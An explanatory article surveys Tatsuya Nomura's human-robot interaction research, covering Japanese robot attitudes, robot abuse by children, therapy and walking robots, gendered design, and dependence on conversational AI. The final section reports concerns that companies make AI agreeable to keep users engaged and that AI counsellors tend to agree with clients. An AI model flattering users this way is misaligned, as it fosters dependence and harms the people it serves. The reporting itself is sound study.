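In the 2024 interview with Ryukoku University, Nomura accepted that Japanese people are fond of robots but said that nobody knows exactly why. He said "there is no data to support" the suggestion that animism is the reason. He also described owners who still look after their Aibo and hold a funeral when it reaches the end of its life. Photographs of these funerals surprise researchers from other countries. The photographs show that some owners have strong feelings for their robots, but they don't establish how common such feelings are in Japan.

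Nomura's own data test the animism explanation only indirectly. The 2014 survey asked whether people had nothing to do with religion or faith, and the answers had almost no correlation with any of the three subscales (between −0.10 and 0.03). But someone can feel that objects have souls without being religious, so this does not rule animism out. *Influence of Religion-Related Values on Moral Care for Robots* (2023), which compares the United States and Japan, attributes moral concern for robots partly to cultural traditions, though moral concern is not the same as fondness.

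Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Acceptance averaged 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations. The Japanese participants reported more emotional threat, averaging 3.19 compared with 2.38 in Germany, a larger difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, but they also expected to enjoy the robot slightly more.

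Zeng and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates which factors influence which others. Social norms were directly linked to acceptance in both Germany and Japan. Usefulness, interest and anger mattered in Germany, while trust, surprise and fear mattered in Japan. Because the answers came from a single survey, these causal claims depend heavily on the method's assumptions. The German respondents also reported more experience with robots, contrary to the idea that Japanese people are unusually familiar with them.

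### Experience, age and general outlook

Differences within Japan may be more useful to designers than national averages. In the 2011 chapter by Nomura and colleagues, people with experience of humanoid robots had less negative attitudes toward interacting with them. Nomura followed this up in *Influences of experiences of robots into Negative Attitudes toward Robots* (2014), which used an online survey of 1,200 people in Japan. People who had met robots in real situations again had less negative attitudes, while age correlated only weakly with negative attitudes.

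Acceptance also depends on the type of robot. In an online survey in November 2019, 500 Japanese adults, with equal numbers of men and women from each age decade between the 20s and 60s, accepted robot vacuum cleaners most, communication robots next and pet robots least. The effect sizes (r) were 0.36 between vacuum cleaners and pet robots, 0.25 between vacuum cleaners and communication robots, and 0.19 between communication robots and pet robots. The low rating for pet robots suggests that Aibo's devoted owners are not typical. People who knew more about what a robot does accepted it more, for all three types. Having seen one in person made a difference only for vacuum cleaners, perhaps because their purpose is obvious.

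The findings on age are less consistent. Nomura's review describes a 2004 museum exhibition where visitors in their 40s were more positive than those in their 20s, and an experiment where older people formed better impressions of a robot than students did. A survey in Rome had found young people more open to household robots. Nomura suggested that age might have opposite effects in Italy and Japan. Having a family member who needed care also affected how people viewed a care robot for the home.

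Most people still learn about robots from the media. In the open-ended survey of 2011, 68% of the Japanese and 57% of the British who answered the question named only fictional sources for their impressions. Media literacy, the ability to judge what one reads and watches, may therefore influence attitudes toward robots. In *Influences of Media Literacy and Experiences of Robots into Negative Attitudes* (2020), Nomura and Horii studied both media literacy and experience with robots. In *Critical Thinking Attitudes and Conservatism* (2023), Nomura studied broader traits that might affect attitudes toward robots.

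### Children who abused a robot

Surveys may predict behaviour poorly. In the review, Nomura noted that people's attitudes toward interacting with robots predicted what they did in front of one, while their attitudes toward emotions predicted whether they accepted robots in a survey. He warned that it might not become clear how people behave around robots in daily life until robots were part of it.

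Children in a shopping mall insulted a robot in a hallway, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked or punched it. In 2015, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues presented a study of why they did this, as Darling reported in *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact, and obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine.

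Most of the children considered the robot human-like, and most had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing so. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. Making a robot more human-like therefore may not protect it. However, the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the study cannot show whether those who left it alone saw it differently. The children may also have had trouble explaining their behavior so soon afterward.

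Kanda and other colleagues tried to prevent abuse with a robot that used a statistical model to predict it and move away in time. According to their summary, quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015), this reduced abuse in a real mall. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda later tested three kinds of robot anger in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024). Only "furious anger" made children obstruct the robot less often.

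### Robots as walking partners

Nomura and Kanda also studied robots as walking companions for older people. In an experiment published in 2019, twenty adults aged 60 to 73 walked on a university campus, once alone and once beside a newer version of Robovie. Half walked alone first. The robot kept pace by predicting where the person would go next, but did not speak.

Participants were more willing to walk again with the robot than alone (p = 0.047), and the robot's presence accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation. But they did not enjoy walking with it significantly more, and they found it harder. In interviews, 18 of the 20 mentioned some difficulty, such as having to match its speed. Sixteen said they looked forward to future improvements, particularly in how it communicated, which partly explains their willingness to walk with it again.

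The second study, published in 2021, involved 23 people at a care facility, with an average age of 88. Twenty needed a cane, walker or similar aid, and about half had a diagnosis of dementia. Each walked up and down a 47-metre corridor with only a member of staff following them, and on another day did the same with the robot. An operator made the robot chat about food, sport and the weather, but hardly anyone replied.

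The participants rated their enjoyment by pointing to one of five faces, because many would have struggled with a written questionnaire. They enjoyed the walk with the robot more (p = 0.009), and more of them smiled or laughed at the end. Anxiety and the number of steps did not differ significantly.

Everyone walked alone first, then with the robot two to seven weeks later, so the order may have affected the results. Two experimenters also followed each participant during the walk with the robot, and some of the enjoyment may have come from this extra attention. Neither study compared the robot with a human companion.

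## Therapy, gender and the ethics of robot design

Conversation is much of the treatment in therapy, whereas the robots that walked beside older people hardly needed to talk. Nomura had been asking since 2003 what might go wrong if a machine replaced the therapist.

### Double binds in therapy

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and three colleagues described the "double bind" in 1956. Someone in a double bind receives contradictory messages and can neither escape nor comment on the contradiction. For example, a mother may tell her child to come and hug her, then stiffen when the child does. The child is in the wrong whether they obey or keep away, and mentioning the problem makes the mother angry. Bateson's group proposed that such contradictions within a family predispose its members to schizophrenia. Researchers have largely abandoned this explanation, but family therapists still use the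 term.

In *Sociological Consideration of Mental Therapy using Computers and Robots*, Nomura (2003) argued that two social trends, psychologism and rationalism, could help counselling software and therapy robots to spread. Psychologism is the habit of tracing people's troubles to their own minds and overlooking their social circumstances, and rationalism is the preference for efficient and measurable methods. Nomura doubted that AI could easily draw out the parts of a client's inner self that are hard to put into words. He also warned that these therapies might put clients in something like a double bind.

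In a hypothetical example, a robot counsellor says warmly that it understands how the client feels, but its face does not move and its next question ignores what the client has just said. The client is supposed to confide in the robot as if it cared, while knowing that it may not be able to care. Complaining does not help, because the program cannot discuss the contradiction, and leaving means giving up the treatment.

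While at Hannan University, Nomura also tried to define the double bind less ambiguously. *On Formal Description of Double Bind Situations* combines theories of three-way relationships with feeling rules, the social norms about which emotions suit a situation. Nomura and N. Okuyama then considered double binds between people and artificial agents in *Psychological Influence of Double-Bind Situations in Human-Agent Interaction* (2007).

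Later work concentrated on one part of the problem, the mismatch between a robot's phrases and its posture. *Tatsuya Nomura* lists a 2010 experiment on this mismatch, and a 2011 article in Japanese examined how it affects people's memory and impressions. The mismatch alone is not a double bind, because a participant in a laboratory can laugh at the robot or leave.

Nomura returned to the general argument in two theoretical papers, *Software agents and robots in mental therapy* (Nomura, 2009) and *Robots in mental therapy*. Both discuss replacing therapists with machines that behave like humans, and the first also discusses policies for using them. The warning therefore rests mainly on sociological reasoning rather than observations of patients.

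Nomura was right that such therapy might spread. 杉原 (Sugihara) of Kyoto University writes in *AI（人工知能）によるカウンセリングの倫理的検討*, a paper on the ethics of AI counselling, that counselling by AI chat is already in use, although most people had expected it to remain impossible for some time. The double bind warning is harder to judge because little is known about how therapy by artificial agents changes people, as Herbener and Damholdt (2025) note in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*.

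### Robots for people with social anxiety

Social anxiety, the fear of being with or judged by other people, can keep people from seeing the counsellors who could treat it. The American Psychiatric Association reported in 2013 that only about half of people with social anxiety disorder receive proper treatment, typically after 15 to 20 years of symptoms. From 2013 to 2016, Nomura led a project on whether a robot could make the first step towards treatment easier. His co-investigators were Kanda, Suzuki and Sachie Yamada of Tokai University.

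According to the final report in KAKEN, clients would first practise conversation with a robot. The robot would gradually look and behave more like a human, until the client was ready to train with a human therapist. It would have to recognise anxiety from posture, gaze and hand movements, and adjust its behaviour as an experienced counsellor would. Counsellors usually pass on this knowledge by word of mouth and through practice, so the team planned to interview them, watch them work and turn what they knew into rules.

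The reported results cover only part of this plan. They consist of experiments, a large survey and a new questionnaire on the rapport people expect to have with a robot. They do not include a working anxiety detector or a trial of the training.

The group published its main experiment in 2020. Nineteen Japanese university students, 11 men and 8 women, each talked about themselves for five minutes to Robovie and for five minutes to a human playing a counsellor. About half met the robot first. The experimenters told the students that Robovie could understand speech, but a hidden operator controlled it. Both counsellors nodded, said "hai" ("yes") after two seconds of silence and, if the silence continued, asked the student to say more.

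A questionnaire with 28 yes-or-no items measured each student's social anxiety. The researchers divided the students at the median into a lower group of 12, with an average score of 4.9, and a higher group of seven, with an average of 18.1. They measured momentary anxiety and tension after a rest, when the students learned whom they would meet, and after the conversation. They subtracted the resting score from the two later ones.

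Students with higher social anxiety felt less anxious when expecting the robot than when expecting the human (p = 0.003). They also tended to feel less tense, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). After the conversation, students in both groups reported less tension with the robot. The particular advantage for socially anxious people therefore appeared before the meeting, when people decide whether to see a counsellor.

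Seven people are very few for such a conclusion. The higher group was also tenser at rest, so comparisons between the groups are hard to interpret. The comparison between robot and human is more reliable, because the researchers subtracted the same resting score from both. But the human counsellor was always of the opposite sex to the student, which may have made that meeting more stressful, especially for anxious students. Neither counsellor gave any advice, so the experiment tested how students respond to a robot that listens more than how they respond to counselling from one.

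In the survey, Suzuki, Yamada and colleagues (2019) asked people about their preferences instead of having them meet a robot. Some preferred robots to humans as conversation partners for many purposes and in many situations. According to the project's final report, people with higher social anxiety tended to prefer robots in more situations. This agrees with the experiment, although people may choose differently when a robot is in front of them.

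Nomura and colleagues proposed using robots early in training and bringing in humans as it progressed, rather than replacing human company with robots. The experiment does not show whether people would make that transition, and someone who finds a robot easier to talk to might instead decide to stay with it.

Yamada now leads a related pilot study (2024 to 2026) on using social robots to help prevent suicide. KAKEN lists Nomura as a participant, but his tasks and any results are undocumented. The database classifies the project as clinical psychology, and Nomura's entry includes "help-seeking" and "mental health" among the keywords for projects led by others. The study may therefore extend the earlier idea that a robot can reach people who avoid asking another person for help.

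### Gender and appearance

People may perceive a therapy robot's voice or body as male or female. Nomura was studying the effects of this before he received grants for gender research from 2020 to 2023. In 2013, he and K. Hayata presented an experiment on how people's values about gender affect their interaction with a small robot. In 2015, he and Y. Kinoshita presented another on whether robots might reproduce gender stereotypes in Japan.

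Nomura set out the main argument in the 2024 interview with Ryukoku University. Designers who want a robot to feel natural try to avoid anything many people would find odd. What seems natural depends partly on the jobs people are used to seeing women and men do, so the most widely accepted design will reflect the majority's stereotypes. The concern is that such robots strengthen those stereotypes.

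One example in the interview is a cover of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's magazine, which showed a female robot doing housework and drew criticism. This effect can occur without anyone intending it. Nomura recalled asking a young researcher why his guide AI looked like a schoolgirl. The researcher had found the figure in the production tools and used it without much thought.

Nomura and Suzuki studied these expectations in a series of Japanese surveys. A survey published in 2022 compared people's own ideas about gender with the gender they expected robots to appear to have in different roles. A 2023 survey related these expectations to personal factors. Suzuki was also first author of three papers on preferences in everyday conversation, in sport and across occupations. The sports paper compared humans, androids (robots built to look human) and mechanical-looking robots.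 This comparison can show whether people apply the same preferences to machines as to human coaches.

Two of Suzuki's papers also considered support for equality between the sexes. A preference for a female receptionist robot, for example, might come from a belief about women's work or simply from habit. If people who strongly support equality have the same preference as everyone else, a belief in traditional roles probably isn't the whole explanation.

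Such surveys are easy to misuse. A company that learns that most customers expect a female nursing robot could take this as a reason to build one, and a design that seems natural would then reproduce the majority's view. In 2020 Nomura published a short paper, "A possibility of inappropriate use of gender studies in human-robot Interaction". The title fits this worry, but it is unclear from it alone which uses he considered inappropriate.

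In 2023, Nomura, Suzuki and Hirokazu Kumazaki published an exploratory survey on how stakeholders differ in their expectations of gendered robots in psychotherapy. Such differences make it harder to call any one design natural. If patients and therapists, for example, expect different things, a clinic that follows the majority will not satisfy both groups.

Attractiveness, like gender, can prompt a stereotype. *Tatsuya Nomura* lists a 2025 paper titled "What is beautiful is good: robot beauty bias toward android-type robots". Psychologists have long used the title's opening phrase for the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. If people judge androids in the same way, a manufacturer could make a robot seem more trustworthy or capable just by giving it a more attractive face.

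### Explaining a design

Designers might try to avoid the problem by making robots gender-neutral. Examples in the interview include SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper, which has no definite gender, and restaurant robots shaped like cats, but Nomura did not treat neutrality as the right answer everywhere. People can also assign a gender to a neutral robot. In Japan, they call Pepper "Pepper-kun", adding a suffix used mostly for boys and young men.

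Ken Miyauchi, a director and chairman of SoftBank, replied in the same publication that it is debatable whether robots need a gender, but he suspected having one would make them more familiar. This is the commercial argument for gendered robots, and it conflicts with Nomura's concern about designs that aim to feel natural.

Nomura holds that the right design for a robot depends on whom it is for and what its designers most want to achieve. Developers should therefore understand how they reached a decision and be able to explain it. He also called for a "robot ethics" to address questions beyond engineering, such as whether affection for a machine is healthy.

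A difficult case for this position is a client who asks for a robot counsellor of a particular gender. Nomura noted that some people would grant the request, while others object to designs based on stereotypes. There is a good case for granting it, because the robot is meant to help the client, who may have been hurt by a man or a woman or may talk more freely to one than the other. A private choice also affects fewer people than a default that every visitor to a shop encounters. But if most clients choose the same gender for the same role, their choices could reproduce the pattern that designers had tried to avoid.

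The duty to explain does not settle such cases. "I found it in the tools" is a poor explanation, but a clear one, such as "our customers preferred it", may lead to the same schoolgirl design. Nomura's standard therefore works well against carelessness but less well against a deliberate decision to profit from a stereotype. To rule out such decisions, developers would also need some agreement on which reasons are good enough.

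Evidence from children suggests that designers might instead use robots to weaken stereotypes. Nomura cited a 2020 experiment by Song-Nichols and Young in which children watched videos of a female robot. Those who saw it haul loads by truck stereotyped less than those who saw it work as an office secretary. Nomura thought similar measures could help reduce gender inequality in Japan.

The experiment supports his view that a robot's role can affect how people think about gender. However, the two groups could differ because the truck robot weakened stereotypes, the secretary robot strengthened them, or both. Watching a video is also very different from living with a robot for years. A designer who tries to change children's beliefs has more to justify than one who follows a customer's wishes, particularly to parents who disagree.

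### Dependence on conversational AI

Nomura has also examined the social effects of generative AI. In *Addiction to interactive artificial agents* (2024), he argued that some people risk becoming addicted to AI programs and robots, especially when they use them for counselling. In 2026 he joined an expert panel on AI and consumer problems set up by the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会) of Japan's Cabinet Office.

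According to 消費者委員会 (2026), Nomura said at the panel's first meeting in February that he would concentrate on dependence. He pointed out that the idea of internet addiction dates from the mid-1990s, yet the American Psychiatric Association's manual still does not list it as a formal disorder. He asked whether dependence on AI would also take 30 years to gain recognition. The World Health Organization has moved faster on a related condition, and its classification of diseases has included gaming disorder since 2022.

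He presented his argument in June. His slides, *対話型AIに対する依存* (野村, 2026), define dependence as a once useful habit that has become automatic, harmful and hard to control. Long hours of use do not count as dependence unless the person's social life suffers. Nomura proposed that dependence on conversational AI has two parts: relying on it as a tool, and relying on it as a companion who always suits one's wishes.

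In the slides, Nomura explained how the second part might develop. Psychologism and rationalism, the trends he had described in 2003, make AI counselling attractive because it helps people manage themselves with little human labour. Counselling encourages people to tell the story of who they are. A human counsellor may help a client change a harmful story, but a client who does not want to change it can turn to an AI that tends to agree. Nomura also expected the risk to increase because young people may enjoy these conversations much as they enjoy games, and socially anxious people tend to find machines easier to talk to.

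In his earlier social anxiety project, ease with robots was a way to bring people into treatment, while here it is a reason they might never stop relying on the robot. The evidence does not show which is more likely, because five minutes of lower tension does not establish dependence. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes reports of both benefits and harms among users of conversational AI, including short-term relief from loneliness, emotional dependence and self-harm.

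Other panel members questioned the argument, according to 消費者委員会's *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第4回）議事録* (2026), the minutes of the June meeting. Tomomi Otsuka, a law professor, asked how anyone could decide that reliance on AI had harmed a person. Nomura admitted that this was very difficult. He gave the example of an isolated parent who is content to consult only AI. If the child's quality of life suffers, he said, other people have to intervene, but the point at which they should do so remains an open question. Otsuka replied that good advice from AI might equally improve the child's life.

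Another member, Tanaka, said that more use of a drug generally brings more risk, whereas conversational AI has many uses and some of them help. Nomura agreed that the existing categories of dependence do not fit conversational AI neatly. He had also told the panel that heavy use does not necessarily weaken critical thinking, and that some research had found that it improved, depending on people's knowledge of AI.

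Nomura is developing a Japanese questionnaire to test these ideas. He argued that existing questionnaires mostly measure how often people do something and miss their emotional attachment. They may also miss *amae*, a Japanese term for the wish to depend on another person's indulgence. By June he had written the items but had not yet tested whether they measured what he intended.

The psychologist Karasawa warned that such a questionnaire could define what counts as dependence and lead people to diagnose themselves. Nomura's answer was to measure several aspects separately and to insist that researchers follow the developers' instructions. Getting researchers to follow the instructions may be hard, because many altered versions of the NARS are in use.

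Nomura was pessimistic about companies. Citing a symposium from the week before, he said that they make AI agreeable so that people keep using it, and that they will not stop. He therefore wanted researchers to find out which personalities are most vulnerable. But he also told the panel that people distrust someone who approves of everything, and suggested that they would trust an AI more if it presented both advantages and disadvantages. If so, companies may have a commercial reason to make their products less agreeable, at least where customers value trust more than comfort.

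Otsuka suggested that the law could require changes instead of leaving them to companies. Nomura did not propose a particular law. Asked whether to intervene in the underlying models or in the applications built on them, he said it depends on where developers can adjust the tendency to agree. He added that Japan could not deal with the problem alone.
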